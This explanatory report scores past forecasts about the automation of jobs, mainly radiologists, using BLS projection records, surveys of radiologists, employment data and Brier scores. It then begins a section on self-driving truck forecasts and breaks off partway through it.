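# How accurate are insiders' forecasts about the automation of their own occupation?

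## What counts as a forecast about a job, and how it can be scored

Since the 1950s, people have worried that computers would take over particular jobs, and forecasts about which jobs, and when, have come in waves. A large share come from the people who do the job and the people who build the technology meant to do it. These two groups often disagree about when a job will be automated, and sometimes about whether it will be at all. Both have made dated forecasts about radiology, truck driving, translation, customer service and programming, and many of those dates have passed. Checking the forecasts takes care, mostly because "automated" has several meanings and forecasters seldom specify which one they mean.

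### Who is forecasting

An insider, or practitioner, is someone who does the job at the time of the forecast. A radiologist knows how much of the working day is spent on tasks other than reading scans and which mistakes would lead to a lawsuit, which outsiders tend to miss. But the radiologist also has a salary and a decade of training at stake, and may not see a new system until a vendor is ready to sell it.

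A developer here is anyone who researches, builds, funds or sells the technology that would do the job. Developers see results before publication and know how fast the error rate is falling. They may also need investors, customers and recruits to believe that automation will come early, and some know only the part of the job that the test data covers.

Some people are both practitioners and developers, such as programmers who build coding assistants and AI researchers who try to automate AI research. They have the knowledge and the stakes of both groups, so the direction of their bias is hard to predict.

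Third parties, such as official statisticians, economists and physicians from another specialty, belong to neither group. Their pay doesn't depend on the answer, but most of what they know about the job and the machine is second-hand. The most useful third party here is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts American jobs. It publishes ten-year projections for about 800 occupations and later checks them.

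All of this is a list of reasons to suspect bias, which is much weaker than finding it in the record.

### Capability, adoption, employment

Someone who predicts that "this job will be automated" could be making any of these forecasts:

- A capability forecast: a machine will perform a stated task to a stated standard by a date.
- An adoption forecast: people will do a given share of the real work with the machine by a date.
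- An employment forecast: the number of jobs, the hours worked or the pay in the occupation will reach a given level by a date.

Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002. A forecaster who predicted in 2000 that a machine would soon vacuum a floor unattended would have been right, but would have been wrong to add that housekeeping jobs would collapse. Handel (2022), in the BLS study *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, found that the number of maids and housekeeping cleaners in the United States fell by only 0.3% between 2008 and 2018. All US jobs grew by 6.6% over that decade, so the occupation's share of employment shrank, but the cleaners were far from being replaced. Scoring a forecast about adoption would require a different measure, the share of professional floor cleaning done by robots.

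Automating one task, such as vacuuming, doesn't necessarily eliminate a job, because most occupations involve a wider mix of tasks than outsiders see. Handel cites an estimate that lawyers spend only about 4% of their billed hours on document review, the legal task most open to software. Employers also tend to redesign a job around a new tool and give the worker other tasks. When a service gets cheaper, people may also buy more of it, which raises the need for workers (the scale effect). Automated financial advice, for instance, may have attracted customers who could never have afforded a human adviser, and so taken no work from human advisers.

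A forecast can also be right about employment for the wrong reason. US telemarketing jobs fell by 51% between 2008 and 2018, a decline that BLS researchers attributed mainly to "do not call" registries and caller ID. Someone who had forecast that fall because they expected machines to make the calls would have been mostly wrong about the cause. A correct employment forecast is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster understood the technology.

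### Resolution and the Brier score

Resolving a forecast means settling whether it came true, by a stated measure on a stated date. A forecast that half of "truckers" will be gone could resolve differently depending on who counts as a trucker. Some estimates of the jobs at risk from self-driving trucks start from three million, a count that includes delivery drivers who also sell. Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers, a narrower occupation, held about 1.7 million jobs, and not all of them drive the long highway routes that suit the technology best.

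A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date by which it is supposed to come true. A forecast with no horizon can never be proved wrong, and a loose horizon can delay the point at which it is. In 2016, for example, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave a bleak outlook for radiology jobs over the next 5 to 10 years, which could mean by 2021 or by 2026.

If the forecaster also states a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

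Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose two people forecast whether a machine will replace most workers in some job by 2025, and one says 90% and the other 30%. If it doesn't happen, the first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second 0.3² = 0.09. If it does, the first scores 0.1² = 0.01 and the second 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%.

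Squaring the error makes stating what one believes the best strategy. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the score on average.

We can learn very little from a single score, though. The person who said 30% and saw the event happen may have been sensible, since things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. We need a series of forecasts to separate judgment from luck, and few people in these disputes have left one. Most didn't state a probability. We can read "will" as 100%, but that is harsh on people who were speaking loosely.

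### Quotations, surveys and worry

Much of the public argument about automation relies on quotations, which are weak evidence of how well a group forecasts. Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, gives a typical example. In 2012, Google's cofounder Sergey Brin predicted that autonomous cars would be widely available within five years. Unlike most such predictions, this one has a time horizon, although "widely available" is open to interpretation. But Atalay chose it to illustrate how forecasts go wrong. People remember quotations that were bold, famous or later embarrassing, and nobody records the cautious remarks other developers made in the same year, so we can't calculate a failure rate from a collection of failed quotations.

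Forecasts from a survey with a known sample can be scored, because the researchers record whom they asked and how many replied, everyone answers the same question, and the answers are on file before anyone knows the outcome. Surveys have their own problems. For example, people with strong views may be more likely to reply, but readers can see such problems and debate how large they are.

Most surveys of workers measure fear. The question "Are you worried that AI will take your job?" specifies no event, date or probability. A worried worker who still has the job ten years later wasn't wrong, because worry depends on the stakes as well as the odds, and even a 5% chance of losing the only trade one knows is a reason to worry. Such surveys can show who feels threatened and whether that changes. To score the answers, researchers would have to ask something like "What is the chance that your occupation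 will have a quarter fewer jobs in 2035 than today?", and they rarely do.

### How often occupations shrink

A forecast is easier to judge if we know the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable cases. Handel followed 669 US occupations from 1999 to 2018. Only 15.1% of them shrank by 25% or more per decade, and those held 9.0% of all jobs in 1999. Twenty-one occupations, with 1% of jobs, shrank by half or more per decade, while 55 grew by half or more.

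He chose the 25% threshold because an occupation that shrinks by 25% in each of two consecutive decades loses 44% of its jobs. That is close to the 47% of US jobs that the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put at high risk, although they estimated which jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two", not how many would be lost. The quotation comes from slides by the Technequality project.

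A forecast that uses only the base rate is hard to beat. For the event "shrinks by 25% or more per decade" across those 669 occupations, someone who gave every occupation a 15% chance would have averaged a Brier score of about 0.13, without knowing anything about the jobs or the machines. Someone who gave every occupation a 90% chance would have averaged 0.69.

The rate also varies with the size of the occupation. Among occupations with more than 250,000 jobs, those that shrank this fast held only 4.9% of the jobs, compared with 13.1% among occupations with fewer than 50,000. An estimate for truck drivers or customer service representatives should therefore start nearer 5% than 15%. All of these figures predate generative AI, and good evidence about a particular technology should move the estimate from that starting point.

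### What neutral forecasters got wrong

BLS has no stake in whether translators or truckers keep their jobs. If self-interest were the main source of error, its projections ought to be much better than anyone else's. Here is how four of them turned out for 2008–18, in Handel's figures:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2008 | Projected change | Actual change | Actual minus projected (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
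| Interpreters and translators | 50,900 | +22.2% | +49.4% | +27.2 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,798,400 | +12.9% | +8.9% | −4.0 |
| Customer service representatives | 2,252,400 | +17.7% | +32.0% | +14.3 |
| Computer programmers | 426,700 | −2.9% | −41.3% | −38.4 |
| All occupations | 150,930,000 | +10.1% | +6.6% | −3.5 |

(Radiologists are missing because BLS doesn't count them separately.)

BLS predicted the direction of change correctly for all four occupations but was badly wrong about its size for three. Its forecasts missed by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 28 points if it had applied the projected 10.1% growth of all jobs to each occupation. It projected too little growth for the occupations that boomed and too little decline for the one that collapsed, so its errors were not consistently optimistic or pessimistic about jobs. Some of this is unavoidable, since any cautious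 forecast will understate extreme outcomes, but those are the outcomes that people argue about.

The programmer figure needs caution because "computer programmer" is a narrow title in US statistics. Over the same decade, the number of applications software engineers grew by 83.4%, against a projected 34.0%. For programmers and applications and systems software engineers combined, BLS projected growth of 21.2%, and the actual figure was 20.9%. The close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that BLS misjudged which job titles people writing software would hold much more than it misjudged how many of them there would be. BLS researchers also attribute the decline in programmer jobs more to offshoring than to automation.

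Totals can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was. Handel judges the BLS projections strong for the whole set of 27 occupations that writers on automation often cite. BLS projected growth of 7.8%, and the set grew by 7.5%. But the total was close only because two errors offset each other. The ten occupations that he classed as exposed only to the newer robots and AI, which were expected to be automated next, grew by 13.9%, against a projected 8.7%. The seventeen that older computing had already affected grew by 2.7%, against a projected 7.1%.

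The wider record also shows some skill, but less than one might hope. BLS evaluated its 2008–18 projections and found that it had correctly predicted growth or decline for 78% of occupations. It was right about which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole 52% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would be. Since no rival projections exist, BLS compares its own with what it calls a naïve model, in which every occupation keeps its old share of all jobs. BLS was closer for 413 occupations, and the naïve model was closer for 324.

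BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the 2014–24 projections correctly predicted the direction of employment change for 86% of major occupational groups. But 18 of the 22 groups grew, so a forecaster who always predicted growth would have scored 82%.

Older reviews by BLS economists reached similar conclusions. Veneri (1997) called the projections to 1995 too conservative, though right about most general trends, and Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that accuracy had not improved over time. Carey and Kasunic (1982) reported that cashiers and bank tellers had ended up with many more jobs than BLS projected when it anticipated a "cashless society".

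### How BLS now builds AI into its projections

As Atalay describes it, BLS economists project population and total output, then each industry's output, then the labour each industry will need. A table called the National Employment Matrix then splits each industry's workers into occupations. Flight attendants, for example, made up 25.8% of the scheduled airline workforce in 2019. Staff account for new technology mostly at this last step, by raising or lowering an occupation's share by hand.

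*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains that BLS adjusts its projections for new technology only when research gives a clear expectation of the effect on jobs. It presents the forecast for photographic process workers as a success. Digital cameras were already replacing film in the early 2000s, so BLS projected a 23.6% decline for 2004–14 before the job figures showed any fall. Employment then dropped by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800, so BLS had projected only about a third of the decline. For truck drivers, BLS made no adjustment for autonomous vehicles, and driver numbers kept growing. The economists also write that displacement tends to take longer than technologists expect. This may well be true, but they offer it as a general observation and don't score any technologists' forecasts.

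For generative AI, BLS staff start with published exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work the technology could assist or perform. BLS's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* describes how they use the scores to choose which occupations to research, then adjust the matrix conservatively. In the 2023–33 round, they used this method to project that employment would fall by 5.0% for customer service representatives and rise by 17.9% for software developers, because they expected cheaper software to increase demand for it. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), the latest round, projects that between 2025 and 2035 office and administrative jobs will fall by 4.0%, computer and mathematical jobs will grow by 7.3%, and total employment will grow by 3.5%.

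BLS reports exposure to AI separately from these numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published with the latest round, it sorts occupations from low to very high exposure and warns that these categories do not forecast employment, adoption or the replacement of workers.

The BLS projections assume full employment in the target year, so they could never show AI causing mass unemployment. They also assume that technology will advance at about its historical pace. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections*, BLS acknowledges that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster, and that it has no data on how AI will affect productivity in each industry. BLS says the projections describe what would happen if its assumptions held, and declines to call them a forecast. A developer who expects AI to break with the past may therefore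 not disagree with a BLS economist who projects 3.5% job growth, since the economist's figure assumes no such break.

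## Radiologists: forecasts of replacement since 2016

In 2016 several prominent people predicted that kind of break for radiology, the medical specialty that interprets X-rays, mammograms, and CT and MRI scans. Researchers had recently used deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, to make computers very good at recognising objects in photographs. Medical scans looked like an obvious next step because they were already digital and hospitals had large archives of them. The most famous of these forecasts was Geoffrey Hinton's. Its longer deadline passed in October 2026, so we can now score it.

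### What outsiders predicted

At a Creative Destruction Lab conference in Toronto on 27 October 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, since the software would be trained on far more scans than any person could see. He added that "it might be ten years", and that "we've got plenty of radiologists already". The fullest transcription is on the web page *Is the singularity near*. Many later accounts unfairly omit the ten-year caveat.

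Hinton made a forecast about capability and also gave advice, and the two should be scored separately. He forecast that software would outperform radiologists by October 2021, or perhaps October 2026, but he didn't say at which tasks or by what measure. His advice also depended on hospitals adopting the software soon after it worked, then needing fewer radiologists, and having enough radiologists already trained to last until then. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, makes much the same distinction. He thinks the forecast about diagnosis was within Hinton's expertise, but that many of the factors behind the advice were outside it. Gans says he found the argument compelling at the time and remembers no pushback from the other AI researchers on stage.

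The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla said in a 2017 podcast that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years, according to AuntMinnie's *Venture capitalist*. In June 2019 he told a Toronto audience that "radiologists are toast", and that any radiologist still practising in ten years "will be killing patients every day". The 2017 forecast failed in 2022. The 2019 forecast runs until June 2029 and is about capability, since it predicts that machines will be so much better that a human reader endangers patients. The two claims aren't quite the same, but his deadline moved back seven years between 2017 and 2019. Khosla's fund was an early investor in Zebra Medical Vision, an Israeli AI company, so he had a financial interest in the outcome.

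Physicians from other specialties made similar predictions. In September 2016, Katie Chockley and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel published *The End of Radiology?* in a leading radiology journal. They described machine learning as the "ultimate threat", which could "end radiology as a thriving specialty". Both phrases appear in *Not So Elementary* (2016), a conference report from the Radiological Society of North America. Emanuel and Ziad Obermeyer also wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists", a line that AuntMinnie quoted in *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?*

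Forecasts that use words like "could" and "much" are hard to score. According to the conference slides *Its Elementary Watson*, Emanuel was more specific in a speech to the American College of Radiology that year, suggesting that computers might replace radiologists within four to five years. The slides are a second-hand account by a radiologist who disagreed with him. If they are accurate, Emanuel, a third party, forecast no more accurately than the developers did.

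### What radiologists predicted

Radiologists who worked on the technology were often nearly as bullish about it as Hinton. *How soon will deep learning affect radiology?* (Ridley) reported a timetable given in August 2016 by Bradley Erickson, a Mayo Clinic radiologist whose lab developed such algorithms. He expected deep learning to produce reports for mammograms and chest X-rays within about five years, and for most CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis and several common MRI and ultrasound exams within ten. Most diagnostic imaging would follow in 15 to 20 years. *Will computers replace radiologists?* (Mitchell, 2016) predicted that computers could be reading most routine tests within ten years, which is closer to an adoption forecast.

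But Erickson didn't expect radiologists to lose their jobs as a result. He thought they would spend more time predicting disease, guiding treatment and doing invasive procedures. RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) reports that Keith Dreyer, another practitioner-developer, at Massachusetts General Hospital, also told colleagues that November that AI would not make them obsolete. He said it would "soon" allow precise reports for "all body parts and all examinations", but didn't give a year.

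Eliot Siegel of the University of Maryland disagreed with Erickson about the technology. In a debate at the same conference, he argued that the advances in image recognition didn't apply to radiology, where the information is far more complex than in a picture of a dog or a cat. He said it was "silly to think we'll be replaced in 20 years or in our lifetimes". He predicted that in 20 years there would be more radiologists, and that computers would write preliminary reports but not primary ones. He also expected regulators to hesitate, and asked whom a patient would sue when the computer made a mistake.

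Other insiders were more worried. In 2016 some radiologists who trained residents (doctors learning the specialty) expected jobs in neuroradiology and abdominal radiology to shrink, and were advising residents against those fields. Two residents had emailed Siegel to ask whether they should quit.

Two surveys of members of the European Society of Radiology give a less selective picture. In *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*, Codari, Melazzini and colleagues (2019) asked members in November and December 2018 whether they expected AI to affect the number of jobs in the next 5–10 years. In *Impact of AI on radiology*, Zanardo, Visser and colleagues (2024) repeated the question between January and March 2024 and also compared members who used AI clinically with those who didn't.

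| AI's expected effect on posts | 2018 | 2024 | AI users, 2024 | Non-users, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More posts | 32.3% | 20.1% | 23.7% | 16.8% |
| Fewer posts | 23.3% | 28.3% | 25.2% | 31.2% |
| No effect | 44.4% | 51.6% | 51.1% | 52.0% |
| Number of replies | 675 | 572 | 274 | 298 |

Only 2.8% of the members contacted replied in 2018, and 2.0% in 2024, so the results reflect the views of people interested enough in AI to answer a survey about it. Radiologists also made up 94% of the 2018 sample but only 61% of the 2024 one, which had many more residents and radiographers (the staff who operate the scanners). Some of the apparent loss of confidence may therefore come from this change in who answered.

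AI users were a little more optimistic than non-users. The evidence for a difference is weak, because a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time even if the two groups did not differ (p = 0.071). It is also unclear whether using the tools reassured people or whether confident people adopted them sooner.

In 2018, 37% of respondents expected AI to increase their total reporting workload and 38% expected a reduction. By 2024, the figures were 47% and 32%. Over the same period, the share using AI in clinical practice rose from 20% to 48%. Respondents therefore became more likely to expect both extra work and fewer posts, which would be surprising if they simply thought AI was about to replace them.

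The 77% of respondents in 2018 who didn't expect AI to reduce the number of posts look right so far, though the evidence is limited. The question was about the effect of AI, which head counts alone can't settle, because posts might grow with an ageing population while AI keeps the growth below what it would have been. The forecast also runs until late 2028, and the outcome figures below are American, while almost all the respondents were European. If we treat the 23.3% who expected a reduction as the group's probability of one, its Brier score so far is 0.233² = 0.05. Khosla's 2017 forecast, read as a certainty, scores 1. But a share of respondents is not really a probability, since a group in which everyone sees a 23% risk is very different from one in which about a quarter are certain of a reduction.

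Fear was more common than any firm expectation of job loss. In another survey, between April and July 2019, 1,041 radiologists and residents, most of them in Europe, answered a question about whether AI was putting the diagnostic radiologist's job in danger. Thirteen percent answered yes and 25% maybe, and the researchers counted both groups as fearing replacement, which produced the often-cited figure of 38%. Yet 82% of those 401 people expected the role to change without radiologists being replaced. Only 65 people, or 6% of the sample, expected replacement. Of these, 42 expected it to be full, and 23 expected it to be partial, with falling demand for radiologists.

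In that survey, respondents who knew less about AI were more likely to be afraid. Compared with the reference group, those with basic knowledge had 1.56 times the odds of being afraid, while those with intermediate and advanced knowledge had 0.40 and 0.43 times the odds. The better-informed respondents' views were closer to what has since happened to jobs. This doesn't show that learning about AI made them better forecasters, because people who like a technology tend to learn more about it. Younger respondents were also more afraid, which makes sense because they had more of their careers ahead of them.

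The companies selling radiology software were mostly not predicting replacement either. Mulryan, Ni Chleirigh and colleagues (2022), in *An evaluation of information online on artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, classified 248 web pages found through Google in early 2021. Of the commercial pages, 66% took a positive view of AI's effect on the field and none took a negative one. Of the pages by radiologists, 46% were positive and 4% negative. "Positive" could mean more employment, better care or greater efficiency, so these results can't be scored as forecasts. Companies that sell to radiologists also have an obvious reason not to tell them they will be replaced, which an investor like Khosla or a computer scientist like Hinton does not have.

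### Jobs, pay and adoption by 2026

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the past ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, a health economist at the University of Virginia (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology postings, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Hospitals were also still training new radiologists, with a record 1,208 diagnostic residency positions in 2025, according to Gans.

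The Mayo Clinic, where Erickson made his forecasts, employed about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Its radiology department also uses more than 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Mayo is one rich and growing employer, and its radiology staff grew several times faster than the profession, so its example shows only that an employer can use AI heavily while hiring rapidly.

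BLS now projects that employment of radiologists will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to a CNN report that appears in GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). BLS's 2008–18 figures had no separate entry for radiologists. A report from the American College of Radiology forecast that the supply of radiologists would grow by 26% over 30 years, or less than 1% a year, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, or a little over 3% a year, which largely explains the shortage.

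On this evidence, Hinton's advice was bad. Radiology training in the United States takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored him and started in 2016 would have finished around 2021 or 2022, when radiologists were in short supply and their pay was rising each year. If hospitals had followed his advice, the shortage would be worse. The forecasts may also have done harm. Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, wrote that they initially made medical students hesitate to choose the specialty. If enough students were discouraged, this could in principle cause a shortage and raise pay, making the forecast look worse than it was. The record number of training places suggests that any such effect didn't last.

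Adoption is harder to measure than employment. The 48% of European respondents who used AI in 2024 are individuals rather than departments, and the figure does not distinguish someone who runs one tool on a few scans a week from someone who uses AI all day. Only 9% of respondents reported that their department had a dedicated AI budget. In the United States, radiology accounted for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved as of February 2026. Siegel had expected the FDA to be wary of letting computers make medical decisions, but the agency has approved many AI devices as aids.

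Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician performs the final read. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* notes that a few products, such as IDx-DR, are cleared to work without a physician looking at the image. But IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, which was never mainly a radiologist's job. Erickson's suggestion that computers could be reading most routine tests by August 2026 therefore did not come true in the United States, unless "reading" includes giving a radiologist a second opinion.

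### How much of the capability claim came true

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He now expected a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most medical images.

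By June 2026 he was less defensive. In an interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called his forecast "a bad prediction". He cited the scale effect, in which cheaper and faster reading leads to more scans, and said he hadn't known much about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the work on a former student who didn't particularly like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

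In the same interview, Hinton said he had predicted in 2016 that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" in about five years. This forecast about adoption is a stronger claim than the one he made on stage, and it clearly failed. He still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists perhaps consulted on a few tricky ones, but he gave no date. When asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know for sure.

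The original claim that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" needs checking task by task, and the evidence is strongest for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

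This is a success for the technology, but the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. It therefore supports Hinton's 2025 forecast that radiologists and AI would work together more than his 2016 forecast that AI would outperform radiologists. The workload figure also depends on the Swedish practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram, since the software let one radiologist read the low-risk cases. Clinics where one radiologist already reads each mammogram could not reduce their workload this way.

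For other tasks, the software is now about as good as specialists. In October 2026, just as Hinton's ten years ended, AuntMinnie's *Artificial intelligence* news page reported that a system matched radiologists at finding prostate cancer on MRI. According to Knowable Magazine, some tools interpret images as well as trained radiologists and sometimes better. Software can also pick out scans that are almost certainly normal. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) reviewed studies in which it did this for up to half of screening mammograms and up to 40% of outpatient X-rays.

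The case is much weaker for scans in general. Most radiology models look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. A radiologist also has to notice findings that nobody asked about. In 2019 Langlotz pointed to a catalogue of nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations, many of them rare. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, said in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the people making the 2016 predictions "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

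Even an AI that scored higher than radiologists on average would not make them redundant. Langlotz gives the example of an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. The radiologist will still catch some of the 5% that the AI misses, because the two make different mistakes, but it is difficult to know when to overrule the AI.

If Hinton meant that software would beat radiologists at some image-reading tasks, he was roughly right by 2026, though probably not by 2021. If he meant image reading as a whole, he missed his five-year date, and the evidence doesn't show that he met the ten-year one. The first interpretation makes his forecast more accurate, but it doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists, who would still be needed if a program were better only at finding one kind of tumour.

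Erickson's timetable did little better. He expected automated reports for mammograms and chest X-rays by 2021 and for most CT scans by 2026. Studies of AI-drafted X-ray reports in practice have since found useful savings, but in December 2025 Langlotz still listed automated report drafting among the applications to expect over the next five years. Siegel underestimated the technology, dismissing advances in image recognition as irrelevant to radiology. Yet both men, who knew radiologists' work better than Hinton did, expected radiologists to keep their jobs, and so far they have.

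### Langlotz's forecast for 2030

Langlotz is a radiologist at Stanford who also develops AI, and in 2019 he disclosed consulting work, stock options in several AI companies and research contracts with scanner manufacturers. His slogan from that year, "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't", has no deadline and would be hard to score. His December 2025 forecast is far more useful because he predicts that AI will reduce the hours radiologists work by 33% in five years, with a range of 14% to 49%, and lists every assumption behind the number.

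He first averaged two observational studies to estimate how radiologists spend their time. They spent 66.7% of it performing and interpreting imaging studies, 5.5% choosing scan settings (protocoling), about 12% communicating, and the rest on other work and personal time. He then estimated how much each of 15 AI applications would reduce the time spent on each task, using published evidence where it existed and his own judgment elsewhere.

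Finally, he multiplied the effects, on the assumption that they are independent. If one tool removes 40% of the work and another saves 20% of what is left, the remaining work is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 of the original, a saving of 52% rather than 60%. For X-rays, his base case has software taking 40% of the images away from humans altogether. Report drafting then saves 20% of the remaining reading time, detection tools 5%, summaries of the patient's history 2%, and triage and disease classification 1% each. Software that looks for additional, unrelated conditions adds 2%. Multiplying all of these gives:

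0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 0.45

Radiologists would thus spend about 55% less time on X-rays. The same calculation gives a saving of about 62% for mammography but only about 26% for CT. The CT figure is lower mainly because he expects software to take over just 3% of those scans without a human.

The 33% seems too high, and Langlotz himself places it towards the upper end of what is likely. It assumes that the time savings are independent, but a summary of the patient's history and a draft report may save some of the same minutes. Normal scans are also usually the quickest to read, so handing 40% of X-rays to a machine would save less than 40% of the reading time, and the remaining X-rays would be harder.

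The time shares are also uncertain. One of the two studies followed 14 radiologists in three Canadian hospitals, and the other followed a single neuroradiology fellow. Gans cites a much lower figure, with diagnosis taking only about a third of a radiologist's time. Langlotz tested a higher share, and the saving rose to 35% when interpretation took 80% of the working day. If interpretation took only a third of the day and AI saved no time on the tasks that took its place, his base-case assumptions would give a saving of roughly 20%.

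The largest uncertainty may be legal. Much of the saving on X-rays and mammograms depends on letting software sign off normal scans without a radiologist, which US public insurers don't currently pay for. Langlotz acknowledges that this may meet significant resistance. If we remove unsupervised sign-off from his base case and keep everything else, the overall saving falls from 33% to about 23%.

He concludes that job loss is unlikely because growth in the number of scans will probably "more than offset" the saved hours. But he didn't model that growth, and his figures don't quite support the claim. He cites a near doubling in the volume of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, over the past decade. Doubling in ten years means growing by about 41% in five. At that rate, total hours would still fall by about 5% (1.41 × 0.67 = 0.95). Scan volume would have to grow by 49% in five years (1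 ÷ 0.67 − 1), or more than 8% a year, to keep total hours constant.

The doubling is probably too high an estimate for the whole country. It comes from a study of inpatients at a single centre, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists’ inpatient workload increases significantly despite dip in disease severity*, and leaves out ordinary X-rays, which CT and MRI have partly replaced. If caseloads instead keep growing at their 2018–25 pace, they will rise by about 18% in five years. The table shows how total hours would change under each assumption if hours grow in proportion to scans.

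| Hours saved by AI | Growth in scans needed to break even | Change in hours if scans grow 18% | Change in hours if scans grow 41.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (low case) | 16% | +1% | +22% |
| 23% (base case without AI-only reading) | 30% | −9% | +9% |
| 33% (base case) | 49% | −21% | −5% |
| 49% (high case) | 96% | −40% | −28% |

Langlotz's conclusion about jobs therefore depends on numbers that he didn't estimate. It fails with his headline saving, even if scan volume keeps doubling every decade, but holds comfortably if the saving is near the bottom of his range and volume grows quickly. The 18% may understate true growth, for example if the caseload figure is per radiologist rather than for the country, but the corrected figure would still be far below 49%.

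A fall in hours need not reduce the number of posts, at least at first, because employers have thousands of vacancies and overworked radiologists might welcome shorter days. The shortage could easily absorb a drop of a few percent, but probably not one of 20%, unless cheaper reading led doctors to order many more scans.

Early evidence on productivity points towards the lower savings. Langlotz found one study reporting a 15% gain from drafting X-ray reports, and no published evidence on time savings for several other applications. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who cofounded the company Rad AI, told Hardner (2026) that saving radiologists an hour a day could raise productivity by 25% or more. But saving an hour in an eight-hour day raises output by only about 14%. The radiologist Andrew Moriarity, in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality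 is far more complicated* (2026), compared healthcare AI to self-driving cars in about 2010, when each needed more people than an ordinary car did.

Researchers can score Langlotz's forecast in December 2030. They will have to measure hours per scan, because the number of radiologists and their total hours don't show how much time the software saved.

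## Truck drivers: forecasts of driverless freight and its arrival

Truck driving looked easier to automate than radiology because long-haul drivers spend most of the day following a highway. Its automation is also easy to verify, since a truck that arrives with an empty cab was clearly driven by a machine. In the late 2010s, truckers became the standard example of workers about to lose their jobs to machines. Driverless trucks began to carry freight in Texas in 2025, later than developers had promised but sooner than many drivers expected. There are still so few that they can have had almost no effect on the number of trucking jobs.

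### What developers promised

Lior Ron cofounded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought in August 2016 for a reported $680 million. Around that time he said that Otto's system would be ready in much less than five years, according to Transport Topics' *Otto’s Autonomous Trucks Drive Almost 24/7 to Refine Technology of Tomorrow*. This capability forecast was fairly modest, because Otto expected to keep a driver aboard to refuel, handle the freight, talk to police at weigh stations and drive everywhere except the highway. In Government Technology's *4 Ways Self Driving Trucks Could Improve Transportation*, Ron also said that Otto could start commercial deployment "in the next couple years". Both forecasts failed, as Uber closed its truck programme in 2018, and in August 2021, five years after the purchase, trucking companies still couldn't buy a system that let the driver stop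 watching the highway.

In March 2017, Ron told a San Francisco conference to expect "broad deployment of driverless trucks on roads within the next 10 years" (WonderHowTo, *Otto Cofounder Claims Autonomous Trucks Will Be Taking Over Highways*, 2017). Vanian took this to mean that the trucks would routinely travel throughout the US freeway network (*In 10 Years, Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Trucking, Says Otto Exec*, 2017). Ron was forecasting adoption, and his ten-year period ends in March 2027.

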